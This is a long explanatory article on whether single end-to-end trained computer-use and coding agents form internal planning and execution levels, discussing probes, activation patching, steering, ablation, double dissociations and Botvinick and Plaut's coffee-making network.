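# Whether agents trained end to end keep separate planning and execution levels inside

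## Agents with a separate planner and agents trained as one model

A computer-use agent is a program that carries out a person's request by operating software. It takes in the screen, clicks or types, and repeats until it finishes. A coding agent works on a code repository in the same way, using commands and file edits instead of clicks. Both are built around a large neural network, usually a language model that also accepts images. Some developers use one model to decide what to do and another to work out how to do it, while others train a single model for the whole job. It is an open research question whether a single model develops an internal division between planning and execution without being designed to have one.

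An agent with two models handles a request to change the delivery address on a shopping site roughly as follows. The planner receives the request, a record of the steps so far and a screenshot, and proposes an action in words, such as "click the 'Account' link at the top right". A grounding model, trained to match descriptions to places on a screen, uses that sentence and the same screenshot to produce pixel coordinates. The surrounding program clicks there, takes a new screenshot and passes it to the planner, which might next propose clicking "Addresses" and, a step later, "Edit". *GTA1* (Savarese, Xiong and Li, 2025) presents an agent that works this way, except that its planner drafts several proposals at each step and a judge model picks one. Actions that need no coordinates, such as typing the new street name, bypass the grounding model.

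In a planner–executor split, one component decides the steps and another carries them out. *CoAct-1* (2025) separates "what to do" from "where/how to act on screen". Some designs have more components. Cradle, one of the agents that *FlashAdventure* (2025) compares on adventure games, has six modules, including separate ones for selecting the next task and for determining executable actions.

Having a separate planner does not make that planner transparent, though. The planner in GTA1 only has to write the next proposal. When it proposes "Account", it is about as hard to tell whether anything inside it already concerns the "Save" button at the bottom of the form as it would be in a single model.

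A single model has no handover. It receives the request, the history and the screenshot, and produces the click itself, coordinates included, often after a stretch of written reasoning. ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) expresses this as one probability distribution, which in words comes to:

$$\pi(\text{thought}, \text{action} \mid \text{request}, \text{current observation}, \text{recent steps}, \text{older steps})$$

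Here $\pi$ is the model, and the terms after the bar are its inputs, which include the recent steps in full and the older ones as compressed summaries. One set of parameters produces both the thought and the coordinates. If the two-model agent opens the wrong page, an engineer can read the sentence the planner sent to the grounder and see which of them made the mistake. The single model may also write out a thought, but nothing in the design guarantees that the click depended on it.

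### What end-to-end training covers

An end-to-end trained agent is a single model trained to map observations and history to actions, with no separately built planner. Developers often call this a "native agent." *Qwen-CUA* (2026), from the Qwen Team and Xlang Lab, describes a current example. The model receives only screenshots and outputs only keyboard and mouse events, and it scored 86.2 on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks. UI-TARS-2 can also issue terminal commands, so it is a coding agent as well. ByteDance reported that it scored 68.7 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair problems.

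Developers give mostly practical reasons for merging the modules. *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) cites deployment and cost. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) adds that modular agents slow down as modules accumulate, and that their reflection on past mistakes is part of the runtime procedure and doesn't change the model's weights. These reasons don't imply that planning disappears in the merged model, or that it survives as a distinct part.

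Some agents are hard to classify. *OmegaUse* (2026) lists AutoGLM among the single-model agents, but AutoGLM has an intermediate interface meant to separate planning from grounding. *FlashAdventure* counts Anthropic's Claude Computer Use and OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent as end-to-end, but both are proprietary, so outsiders mostly can't verify that description.

A good deal also stays outside the model, however it was trained. The scaffold, the program around the model, runs the loop: it takes the screenshot, calls the model, executes the action and calls the model again. It fixes which actions exist. In *CUA-Gym* (2026) the model can call a single function for operating the computer, though it may put several actions in one call, which the scaffold then executes without taking a screenshot in between. ("Select all, type the new postcode" would be a natural candidate.)

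The scaffold also determines how much of its own history the model can see. Qwen-CUA's scaffold keeps up to 20 screenshots. Beyond that, it replaces the oldest ones with a fixed placeholder, ten steps at a time, but leaves the model's earlier reasoning and actions in the conversation, so a plan written out at step 1 is still readable at step 30. The scaffold in *SEAM* (2026), a test of how computer-use agents handle harmful tasks, keeps two earlier screenshots and the text of earlier replies and actions, but does not send back reasoning from earlier turns. If a plan appeared only in that reasoning, the model has to work it out again on the next turn from the request, the screen and the record of what it did. An agent can therefore appear to hold a steady plan when it is rebuilding a similar one at every step.

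### Strategic, tactical and operational levels

The idea that control comes in levels is older than these agents, and its best-known version concerns driving a car. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016, divides driving into strategic, tactical and operational effort, and credits the division to a 1985 paper by the psychologist John Michon. J3016 also defines a separate scale, the six "levels of driving automation" from 0 to 5, which measures how much of the driving a machine takes over. The timescales below follow *Learning Personalized Discretionary Lane-Change Initiation for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2020), and the last column applies the strategic, tactical and operational levels to the address task by analogy.

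| Control level | In driving | Timescale | Changing an address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Whether and where to go, which route | Minutes to hours | Going through the account settings and not through an open order |
| Tactical | Overtaking, changing lanes, choosing a speed | Seconds | Filling in the form, closing a pop-up that covers it |
| Operational | Small corrections to steering and braking | Hundreds of milliseconds | Putting the pointer on "Save" |

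The levels are also ordered. *Driving Difficulties and Adaptive Strategies*, a study of drivers after mild brain injury, describes Michon's model as one in which manoeuvres derive from the goals the driver set at the strategic level. The timescales carry over to software less well than the ordering does. A computer-use agent calls the same network to choose a route through a site and to aim at a button, and both may take a few seconds. The decisions can still differ in how long they stay in force. Going through the account settings is a subgoal, an intermediate aim that holds over many actions, while a pair of coordinates is used for one click.

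This scheme is useful here because it defines the levels by what a driver has to do and leaves open what mechanism does it. J3016 labels its diagram of the driving task a schematic, "not a control diagram", and assigns some subtasks, such as monitoring the road and responding to events, to both the operational and tactical levels. *Model-based estimation of the state of vehicle automation* points out that in manual driving, one person performs the subtasks of all three levels. A single network could in principle also perform them all.

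Anyone can describe a competent driver in terms of the three levels, even if the driver has no internal division that matches them. Similarly, an agent that picks a sensible route through a website and then hits the right buttons has performed both planning and execution, but a single undivided process could do both.

*Single-step Options for Adversary Driving* (2019) calls end-to-end systems "flat" because the network takes in raw observations and outputs the best elementary action for the moment. The term describes the interface accurately, but it is an assumption about what happens between input and output. The paper prefers hierarchy because a safety driver cannot react quickly to a stream of steering values, but can react to a notice that the car will keep its lane for the next two seconds. A planning level inside a single model would offer something similar if people could find and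 read it.

### What happens inside the model in one step

Most current agents of this kind run on a transformer, the network design behind large language models. A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, which are small units of input and output. A text token is a word or part of a word. An image encoder converts patches of a screenshot into entries in the same sequence. *CUA-Gym* limits each screenshot to the area of 2,048 squares of 32 by 32 pixels.

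At each position in the sequence the network keeps a vector, a list of typically several thousand numbers. The vector starts as a plain encoding of the token and then passes through a stack of processing blocks, the network layers, often several dozen of them. Each one reads the vectors at its own and earlier positions, computes an adjustment and adds it:

$$h_t^{(\ell+1)} = h_t^{(\ell)} + f^{(\ell)}\left(h_1^{(\ell)}, \dots, h_t^{(\ell)}\right)$$

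Here $h_t^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at position $t$ on entering network layer $\ell$, and $f^{(\ell)}$ is what that layer computes. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so information that an early layer writes can stay available to all the later ones. Each position can also draw on earlier positions, so something the network computed while reading the request can still affect its choice of a click much later.

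A forward pass is one run through the whole stack, from input to the next output token. At the end, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, the program picks one and appends it, and the next pass begins. An action such as click(350,600) takes several tokens and so several passes. The network outputs "click" before the coordinates, so even a single click has a slight order of "what" before "where". Only the sequence and the activity computed from it carry over from one pass to the next. When the scaffold deletes part of the history, the information computed at those positions is lost too, unless later positions that stay in the sequence had already incorporated it.

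Writers on agents use the word "layer" in two senses. A network layer is one of the stacked blocks just described. *Single-step Options for Adversary Driving* uses "layer" to mean a stage of control when it says that end-to-end driving has "only a single layer of decision hierarchy", even though the driving networks have many network layers. "Control level" is a clearer term for a functional stage such as choosing subgoals or choosing the next click. A control level may draw on many network layers, some of which may also contribute to other control levels. The "experts" in a mixture-of-experts model such as Qwen-CUA are blocks of parameters, a few of which the network selects for each token, and should not be taken for a planner and an executor.

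Training sets the numbers inside each network layer. It starts with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token across a large body of text and often images. That text includes recipes, manuals and how-to guides, so a model has been trained on many human plans before it first clicks on anything. ByteDance started UI-TARS-2 from an existing pretrained model, continued pretraining with tutorials and demonstrations, and then fine-tuned it on worked examples of tasks.

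Reinforcement learning usually comes last. The model attempts tasks, a program scores the results, and the training procedure makes the choices in better-scoring attempts more likely. For Qwen-CUA, the developers run a group of attempts at the same task and give attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$ between 0 and 1 according to the final state of the computer. They then compute an advantage:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \delta}$$

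where $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\delta$ is a small constant that keeps the division stable. Every token that the model generated in attempt $i$, whether reasoning or click, shares that one advantage. An attempt that found the right form and then hit "Cancel" counts against the good choice of form as much as against the bad click, and only across many attempts can training sort out which was at fault. Compare the grounding model in GTA1, which earns a reward of 1 when its click lands inside the target element and 0 otherwise. There the designers drew the boundary between planning and execution and trained one side of it separately. The reward for Qwen-CUA contains no such boundary, so if one exists inside the model, it formed because it was useful or because pretraining had already put it there.

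However, developers do teach these models to write plans. The Qwen-CUA developers had a model add step-by-step rationales to human demonstrations, including task decomposition and progress tracking. ByteDance asked annotators to think aloud while they worked. A single model that writes a plan before acting may therefore be imitating its training examples, and the plan alone is weak evidence of how the network chooses its clicks.

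### Three strengths of the question

"Does the model plan internally?" runs together three claims of increasing strength.

1. The information claim: activity inside the model carries information about later steps. When the agent clicks "Account", something in the residual stream already indicates that it will go on to edit an address and not, say, a password.
2. The control claim: a functional level inside the model uses that information to direct actions. If researchers changed the subgoal from editing the address to deleting it, the later clicks would follow the new subgoal, and the agent would still hit the buttons it aimed at.
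3. The location claim: that level sits in an identifiable place, such as a range of network layers, a set of token positions or a particular pattern in the residual stream, and researchers can find it again on other tasks.

Evidence for the information claim is the easiest to find, but also the easiest to overrate. The user's request already mentions an address, and most address forms end in a "Save" button, so much about the later steps can be predicted from the input alone. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a property off the network's activity, may pick up that information whether or not the model uses it. Testing the control claim requires interventions, such as swapping in activity from another run or steering it in a chosen direction. The control claim could also hold while the location claim fails, if planning is spread across the whole network or happens in different places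 for different tasks.

A readout of "about to delete the address" helps a person overseeing the agent only if the network activity it is based on causes the agent's clicks and the person knows where in the network to look.

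## What would count as a planning level inside a single model

A planning level inside a single model would be a stage that chooses a subgoal, such as editing the address, and constrains the individual clicks until that subgoal is done. Researchers can't see such a stage directly, so they have to work out beforehand what evidence it would produce. Five tests cover most of that evidence.

1. Encoding: activity inside the model carries information about later steps before the agent takes them. While the agent clicks "Account", something already distinguishes an address edit from a password change.
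2. Use: changing that activity changes the later steps.
3. Stability: the activity stays the same while single actions vary. If a pop-up appears or the "Save" button moves, the clicks change but the subgoal doesn't.
4. Dissociation: researchers can disturb the choice of subgoal without harming the skill of clicking, and disturb clicking without changing the subgoal.
5. Direction: the subgoal influences the clicks more than the clicks influence the subgoal.

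The list is this reference's own synthesis. The tests for encoding and use come from research on language models, those for dissociation and direction come from the study of the brain, and the one for stability comes from the definition of a subgoal. Encoding tests the information claim, and the other four test the control claim. The location claim doesn't need a separate test, because researchers already have to choose a place in the model to intervene. The claim holds if intervening at the same place keeps working on other tasks.

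### Reading later steps with a linear probe

The usual way to test encoding is a linear probe. Researchers run the agent on many tasks and save the residual stream vector $h$ at one network layer and one position, say the last token before each click. They label each vector with a fact about a later step, such as which settings page the agent will have open three steps from now. Then they fit a small classifier to these pairs and leave the model itself unchanged:

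$$p = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

$W$ holds one row of weights for each possible page, and $b$ holds one constant for each. Together they give every page a score, and softmax turns these into probabilities that add up to 1. Fitting adjusts $W$ and $b$ until the correct pages get high probabilities. The probe is then checked on vectors it was not fitted to.

A probe can do well here without detecting a plan. For example, it can do the computation itself, by learning that requests with the words "delivery address" lead to the Addresses page. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from a vector that preserves its input.

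Their remedy is the control task. They fitted probes to name the part of speech of each word from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

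A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Because the two probes are about equally accurate on the real task, the difference in selectivity is a fairly strong reason to prefer linear probes, though the linear probe evidently memorised a lot too.

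*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is much more trivial than real language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, while its random tag never varies. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with description length, roughly the number of bits needed to transmit the labels given the vectors, which also reflects the effort of fitting the probe. Even if both criticisms are right, a probe's result still has to be compared with something.

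In an agent, the obvious thing for a probe to memorise is how far along the run is, since "Save" tends to come near the end. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem. Its probes predict which states in a chain of reasoning recover the answer when patched into another run, and early states succeed more often. The control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the link between position and success. The real probes' AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, is higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

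### Task difficulty and labels that rarely change

A probe may also detect how hard the task is. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, fitted probes to predict whether a coding agent's program would pass its tests some number of steps later. An agent will probably fix an easy bug eventually, so a probe that detects only task difficulty would beat chance at almost any number of steps ahead. The study put all runs on a given task into either the fitting data or the test data, and checked that the probes carried over to a second benchmark. Holding out tasks guards well against probes that memorise particular tasks but only weakly against probes that detect difficulty, because new tasks also vary in difficulty.

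A second probe, fit to the task description or to the vector from before the agent's first action, would provide a baseline for measuring how much the later vector adds. Comparing successful and failed runs of the same task would be even better. Silva and colleagues ran each task up to ten times, which gives the kind of data needed for this comparison.

A subtler problem is that the labels change slowly. In the same study, each label stays in force until the agent's next edit, and the median run had 52 steps but only two edits was the median number. The label ten steps ahead is therefore often the same as the current one, so a probe that decodes only the current label will appear to predict the later one. Neuroscientists have met this problem in recordings from animals. Two quantities that both drift slowly will often correlate by chance, and Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) showed in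 *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* that even weak correlations over time in the recordings can make neurons appear to represent the value of an action when they don't.

Shuffling the labels and refitting the probe is the simplest control, but it may not show whether long runs of identical labels inflated the original score. When Silva and colleagues did this, their probes fell to 0.50, which rules out probes that can fit any set of labels. However, a shuffle that moves labels one at a time also breaks up the long runs, so the control probe can't benefit from them as the original probe might have.

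Better controls preserve how slowly the signals change. *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* describes a test that pairs neural activity with behaviour from a different session, which changes just as slowly but is unrelated to that activity. For an agent, this would mean pairing one run's activity with another run's labels. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* instead uses the change in activity from one trial to the next to predict the change in a value. The easiest option for an agent is to compare the probe's score with that of a rule that always predicts "no change", and to report results separately for the steps where the label changes.

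### Changing the activity and watching the clicks

Even a probe that survives all of these controls tests only encoding. Testing use takes an intervention.

Activation patching copies activity from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a general procedure, which would look like this for the shopping site. Choose two requests that differ only in the subgoal, "change my delivery address" and "change my password", with the same screenshot. Run the address request and save its activity. Run the password request normally and record the click. Then run the password request again, but overwrite the vector at one position $t$ and network layer $\ell$:

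$$h_t^{(\ell)}(\text{password run}) \leftarrow h_t^{(\ell)}(\text{address run})$$

If the click moves from "Security" to "Addresses", the copied activity was enough to redirect the agent. Heimersheim and Nanda mostly recommend measuring the shift as a difference in logits, the scores that the model gives its options before the softmax:

$$\Delta = \text{logit}(\text{Addresses}) - \text{logit}(\text{Security})$$

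A logit difference detects effects too small to change the click. It can also mislead, because a patch that merely damages the model may lower the score of "Security" and so raise $\Delta$.

Copying activity from a working run into a spoiled one tests whether that activity is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and copying from a spoiled run into a working one tests whether it is necessary. If the model stores the subgoal in two places and either is enough, spoiling one doesn't change the behaviour. Some networks also have backup components that become active when others fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. A small effect from spoiling one place is therefore poor evidence that the place is unimportant.

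Patching also needs controls. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026), a study of how language models complete rhymes, patched in a vector of zeros and a vector from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Each produced the target rhyme only occasionally, if at all, so it is unlikely that just any disturbance would produce it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric and of corrupted input can change the conclusions, so a result that holds under only one choice deserves less trust.

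Steering adds a vector to the activity instead of replacing it:

$$h' = h + \alpha v, \qquad v = \bar{h}_{\text{address}} - \bar{h}_{\text{password}}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activity over many runs with one subgoal, so $v$ points from one subgoal towards the other, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. If a single $v$ redirects the agent on many pages and with many buttons, that supports stability as well as use. But a strong enough push can produce behaviour through a mechanism that the model never uses on its own.

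Ablation removes activity. Researchers can overwrite the vector with zeros or with its average over many inputs, or take out only the part that lies along one direction:

$$h' = h - (\hat{v}^{\top} h)\,\hat{v}$$

where $\hat{v}$ is $v$ scaled to length 1. If the agent then loses track of its subgoal, the removed activity was necessary. Overwriting the whole vector is crude, because the vector also holds information about the language of the page, the type of form and much else, and losing any of it may hurt the agent. This is why Heimersheim and Nanda usually prefer patching, which changes only what differs between the two inputs.

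| Method | Encoding | Use | Stability | Dissociation | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Yes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Activation patching | Yes, if the patch works | Yes | Partly | Yes, with two places and two measures | Yes, with a probe on the other level |
| Steering | Weakly | Yes, for sufficiency | Yes, if one vector works across many actions | Yes, with two vectors and two measures | Yes, with a probe on the other level |
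| Ablation | No | Yes, for necessity | No | Yes, with two places and two measures | Partly |

A probe only partly tests stability because the request stays in the context throughout the run, so a steady readout of "address" may reflect the request rather than a subgoal. A fairer test uses requests with several parts, so that the subgoal changes partway through while the request stays the same.

### Competing definitions of planning

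Researchers who say that a model plans use different definitions of planning, which vary mostly in how many of these tests they include.

The weakest criterion requires only that a model's internal state encode information about what it will do later. Silva and colleagues define an agent's "latent programming horizon" as how far ahead a probe can predict properties of its program. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) object to inferring planning from such predictions. They give a strong counterexample, a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, whose future outputs are very predictable even though it doesn't need to plan them.

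Ma and Rui say that a place in the network holds a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can read the coming rhyme word there much better than elsewhere. They call it a "causally active planning site" if replacing the activity there redirects the rhyme. Several of the models they tested had a planning-compatible representation at the end of a line but no causally active planning site there.

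Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, also consider the words in between. They find an internal feature that promotes a particular future word, then suppress it. If the model is planning, this changes the next word and at least one word on the way, and the future word disappears. If the feature matters only just before the word itself, they call it improvisation. They label the case "can't say" if the output turns to nonsense or the future word already appears in the prompt. That last exclusion would remove many cases involving computer-use agents, because users tend to name what they want.

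Hanna and Ameisen's strict definition of planning has two conditions. A representation of a future word must cause the model to produce that word and also to produce earlier words that prepare for it. Their standard example is a model that writes "an" because it is going to write "accountant". Their counterexample is "The capital of Texas is Austin". Activity for "Austin" may be present as early as "Texas", and removing it may prevent the model from writing "Austin", but the model would write "is" anyway, so the second condition isn't met. Nainani and colleagues require only that the words in between change, not that they fit the goal.

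An agent would meet the strict definition if it copied a postcode from an email before opening the address form, and did so because its internal activity already represented the field it would fill in later. An agent that settles on "edit the address" and then clicks whatever each page makes obvious would not meet it, but might still have a planning level by the five tests if its subgoal directs the clicks, persists, and can change without loss of skill. A model could also meet the strict definition with a single mechanism, because the definition doesn't mention execution skill. So evidence that a model works backwards from a goal doesn't show whether planning and execution are separate inside it.

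### A double dissociation with invented numbers

Neuropsychologists use double dissociations as a standard argument that two functions are separate. According to *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, if one brain lesion impairs speech production but not comprehension, and a lesion elsewhere impairs comprehension but not production, the two areas are relatively independent in function.

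The agent version needs two interventions and two measures. Suppose researchers suspect that place P holds the subgoal and place E aims the clicks. They patch each place in turn, over many runs of the address task, and record how often the agent keeps its original subgoal and how often its clicks hit the intended element. The percentages below are invented.

| Intervention | Two levels: keeps subgoal | Two levels: clicks hit | One mechanism: keeps subgoal | One mechanism: clicks hit |
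|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 94% | 96% | 94% |
| Patch P | 18% | 92% | 45% | 50% |
| Patch E | 93% | 41% | 52% | 47% |

If the agent has separate planning and execution levels, patching P may make it try to delete the address instead of editing it, but it will click "Delete" as reliably as it would have clicked "Edit". Patching E leaves it trying to edit the address but makes it miss the buttons. If the agent has one undivided mechanism, each patch lowers both scores, because the same activity handles planning and execution.

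Both rows of interventions are necessary. If patching P changed the subgoal but not the clicks, and no intervention did the reverse, a single mechanism might still produce both, with subgoal choice failing first under mild damage because it is easier to disrupt.

Researchers have to score each click against the agent's current subgoal, not the original request. Otherwise, when the agent wrongly chooses to delete something, an accurate click on "Delete" counts as a miss and the dissociation doesn't show up in the results. They also have to score the choice of subgoal separately from task completion, because an agent that can't click accurately will fail the task even when it chooses the right subgoals.

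A double dissociation can still be misleading. *Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* reports on 30 patients with damage to a particular nerve tract. One named 95% of pictures correctly but repeated only 60% of words, while another named 28% and repeated 100%, which looks like a double dissociation. Yet across the whole group, the two scores were positively correlated (0.73). A researcher who searches thousands of places in a network will likewise probably find some pair that dissociates by chance. Choosing P and E on one set of tasks and filling in the table on another addresses this problem. *Systemic neuropsychology* raises the deeper objection that double dissociations can arise in distributed networks with no separable components. The table would then correctly describe how the agent behaves under damage without showing that it has two separate parts.

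### Which level directs the other

A planning level has to direct the execution level, not just be separable from it. Sight and hearing, for example, are separable, but neither directs the other. Studies of the human frontal cortex suggest how to test whether one level directs another. *A guide for concurrent TMS-fMRI to investigate functional brain networks* describes using magnetic pulses to stimulate the prefrontal cortex, which handles rules and context. This changed activity in regions further back, towards those that control movement. Stimulating the motor cortex did not activate the regions in front of it.

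A naive version of this test is far too easy for a transformer to pass, because within a forward pass each network layer can influence only later ones. A researcher who looks for the subgoal in layer 20 and the click in layer 40 will find that layer 20 influences layer 40 and not the reverse, whatever the two layers compute.

A fairer comparison would span several steps, because a click can affect the subgoal through the next screenshot. Researchers would change the subgoal at step 5 and count how many later clicks change, then change the click at step 5 and check whether the subgoal changes at step 6. The click's effect should be smaller than the subgoal's but not zero, because an agent that finds no "Edit" button ought to reconsider its subgoal. The relative size of the two effects may also depend on the task. *The hierarchical organization of the lateral prefrontal cortex* found that the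 direction of influence between frontal regions shifted with task demands, so results from easy pages might not hold on hard ones.

### Separation in degrees

A trained network is unlikely to give a result as clean as the invented table, and it doesn't need to. Herbert Simon's "The Architecture of Complexity" (1962) describes "nearly decomposable" systems, in which the interactions between parts are weak but not negligible. His example is a building whose rooms have well-insulated walls and are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. After a few hours, the cubicles in each room are at about the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After some days, the temperature is nearly even throughout the building.

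The invented table can express this as a number. Subtracting each percentage from its baseline gives the drop that each patch causes, with P and E as the rows and subgoal and clicks as the columns:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 78 & 2 \\ 3 & 53 \end{pmatrix} \text{ for two levels}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 51 & 44 \\ 44 & 47 \end{pmatrix} \text{ for one mechanism}$$

Dividing the unintended drop in each row by the intended one gives a rough measure of leakage. The ratios are 2/78 and 3/53 (about 0.03 and 0.06) with two levels, and about 0.86 and 0.94 with one mechanism. Real agents could fall anywhere between, and no particular value marks where a planning level begins.

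Simon also says that each part of a nearly decomposable system behaves almost independently over short periods, and over long periods depends on the other parts only in an aggregate way. For the agent, this would mean that clicking depends on the current subgoal but not on how the model arrived at it, and that the choice of the next subgoal depends on whether the form was saved but not on exactly where the pointer landed.

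There are reasons to expect at least some leakage. All the layers share one residual stream, and training like Qwen-CUA's, which gives one score per attempt, doesn't directly penalise a network for mixing subgoals and clicks. How much leakage is tolerable depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants to read the subgoal can tolerate a fair amount, as long as the clicks follow the subgoal they read. Someone who wants to replace a harmful subgoal and keep the agent competent needs little leakage from P into clicking.

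## What behaviour alone can show

Orderly stages in an agent's behaviour don't prove that something inside the agent represents those stages. An agent changing an address, for example, might open the account settings, find the address form, fill it in and save it, taking several clicks at each stage. Psychologists long inferred internal representations from similar behaviour in people. Because everyday tasks divide into subtasks and subtasks into movements, they built models in which a unit for "make coffee" activates a unit for "add sugar", which in turn activates units for single movements. In 2004 a small neural network produced the same kind of behaviour without such units, and the argument that followed is still the best guide to how much behaviour can show.

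### A network that makes coffee

Botvinick and Plaut (2004), in *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies*, trained a recurrent network, meaning one that feeds its previous internal state back in at each step, to make instant coffee in a simulated kitchen. The network receives the features of the object it is looking at and of the object it is holding, for instance "packet, foil, untorn". It has 50 hidden units between input and output, and 19 output units that stand for actions such as "pour" or "look at the spoon". Leaving out constants, each step amounts to

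$$h_t = \sigma(W x_t + U h_{t-1}), \qquad y_t = \sigma(V h_t)$$

where $x_t$ is the input, $h_t$ the activity of the hidden units, $y_t$ the activity of the output units, and $\sigma$ squeezes every value into the range from 0 to 1. $W$, $U$ and $V$ are the learned connections. The most active output unit determines the action, the simulated kitchen changes accordingly, and the next step begins. Anything the network remembers about earlier steps has to be in $h_{t-1}$.

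In the version that the paper lists in full, making coffee takes 37 steps, which cover adding the grounds, adding sugar, adding cream and drinking. The network learned four versions, which differed in whether sugar or cream came first and in whether the sugar came from a packet or a bowl. It also learned to make tea, which includes the same sugar-adding subtask but no cream. This overlap makes the problem hard because, after the sugar is stirred in, the input may be the same for both drinks, a cup of brown liquid and a spoon in the hand. The right next action is to put the spoon down if the network is making tea and to look for the cream carton if it is making coffee. An instruction unit could indicate which drink to make, but only on the first step.

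The trained network made no errors in 300 test runs. In the 100 runs with no instruction, it made coffee 55 times and tea 45 times, always completing one of the sequences it had learned.

Botvinick and Plaut plotted the network's hidden activity during sugar-adding to see how it kept track. The paths for coffee and tea had nearly the same shape, which reflected the current step, but one path was slightly shifted from the other, depending on the drink. They call this "shading". The same 50 units carried both kinds of information at once.

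They also ran what people would now call a steering experiment, holding the input fixed at the end of sugar-adding and gradually moving the hidden activity from its tea pattern to its coffee pattern. The network's preferred action changed from putting down the spoon to looking for the carton. So by the tests for a planning level, the network encodes which task it is doing and uses that information, but it has no unit or group of units reserved for the task.

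This result does not rule out a hierarchy inside the network. A consistent shift in one direction could itself be a control level, if moving along it changed the task without affecting the skill of tearing packets. The paper shows this for only one action at one step, which is too little to decide. The network is a clear counterexample to inferring separate parts from staged behaviour, but a less clear one to inferring only a separable pattern.

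A variation on the task shows why an undivided system may have an advantage. A waiter serves three regulars, who take zero, one and two spoonfuls of sugar. A strict hierarchy needs either one sugar-adding unit, which can't vary with the customer, or several, which don't capture how much the versions share. The retrained network handled all three orders without error, using similar internal paths where the steps were shared. Similar cases are common in software. Filling in an address form is nearly the same job for a delivery address and a billing address, and an agent that treated "fill in the form" as a fixed routine would miss the differences.

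### Errors that look like failures of planning

People make characteristic mistakes in routine tasks. William James described absent-minded people who go to the bedroom to dress for dinner, take off one garment after another and end up in bed. Such slips tend to happen where one subtask ends and another begins, and the wrong actions usually form a familiar sequence that would have been right in another situation.

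Botvinick and Plaut reproduced this by adding random noise to the hidden activity after each step. At low noise, most errors came at the transitions between subtasks, and the subtasks usually stayed intact. The network added sugar twice, skipped it, or put cream in the tea. The odds of cream going into the tea rose with the share of coffee in training, from 0.02 when tea was five times as common as coffee to 0.07 when the two were equally common and 0.15 when coffee was five times as common.

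These runs came from a single mechanism, and the noise affected all of it, but an observer who saw only the behaviour would probably report that the planner was failing while the executor worked normally. Choosing the next subtask failed first because the internal patterns for "sugar already added" and "sugar not yet added" were close together, so a small disturbance could turn one into the other. The patterns for opening a carton and pouring from it were further apart.

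More noise also broke up the subtasks. Botvinick and Plaut counted actions that fell outside any completed subtask, a measure earlier researchers had used for patients with brain damage. These made up 1% of actions at a noise variance of 0.10, 11% at 0.30 and 58% at 0.50. Performance declined smoothly, with no point at which a second component started to fail.

In the low-noise runs, a single mechanism thus produced a one-way dissociation, in which the order of the subtasks broke down but pouring and tearing did not. A double dissociation would also require a disturbance that ruins pouring and tearing but leaves the order of the subtasks intact.

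Errors can also begin inside the network several steps before they show in its behaviour. When the network added sugar a second time, its internal state had usually drifted towards "no sugar yet" several steps earlier, while it was still adding cream correctly. The drift didn't affect its actions until the end of the subtask, when the lost information first mattered. Botvinick and Plaut therefore predicted that a distraction in the middle of a subtask would cause more errors at the next transition than a distraction right before that transition. Botvinick and Bylsma confirmed this in people who made coffee repeatedly while being interrupted.

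The fit to human data isn't perfect. Omissions made up 77% of the network's errors at one noise level, compared with roughly 30 to 40% across several studies of patients. Botvinick and Plaut put more weight on the trend, which is the same in the network and the patients. Omissions make up a growing share of errors as errors become more frequent.

### The objections of Cooper and Shallice

In 2000, the psychologists Richard Cooper and Tim Shallice published a hierarchical model of coffee-making. Its lowest units stand for simple actions and its higher ones for larger parts of the task, and "goal nodes" control how activation flows between them. According to Botvinick and Plaut, the model needed different kinds of damage to produce different slips and didn't reproduce the growing share of omissions. Cooper and Shallice also built the hierarchy in by hand, so the model didn't explain how anyone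 would learn it.

Cooper and Shallice (2006) compared the two models directly in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*. They read the 2004 paper as claiming that schemas (stored routines such as "add sugar") and goals are epiphenomenal in routine behaviour, meaning that they describe what a person does without causing it. They hold that explicit schemas and goals do cause behaviour and are needed to explain flexible action.

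Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, replied that the critique mistook details of one implementation for points of theory and underestimated what recurrent networks in general can compute. Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Structured representations in the control of behavior cannot be so easily dismissed*, rejected that defence, pointing out that Botvinick and Plaut had proposed several adjustments to the network without addressing how they might interact. They also returned to the training set's role in the network's normal behaviour and errors.

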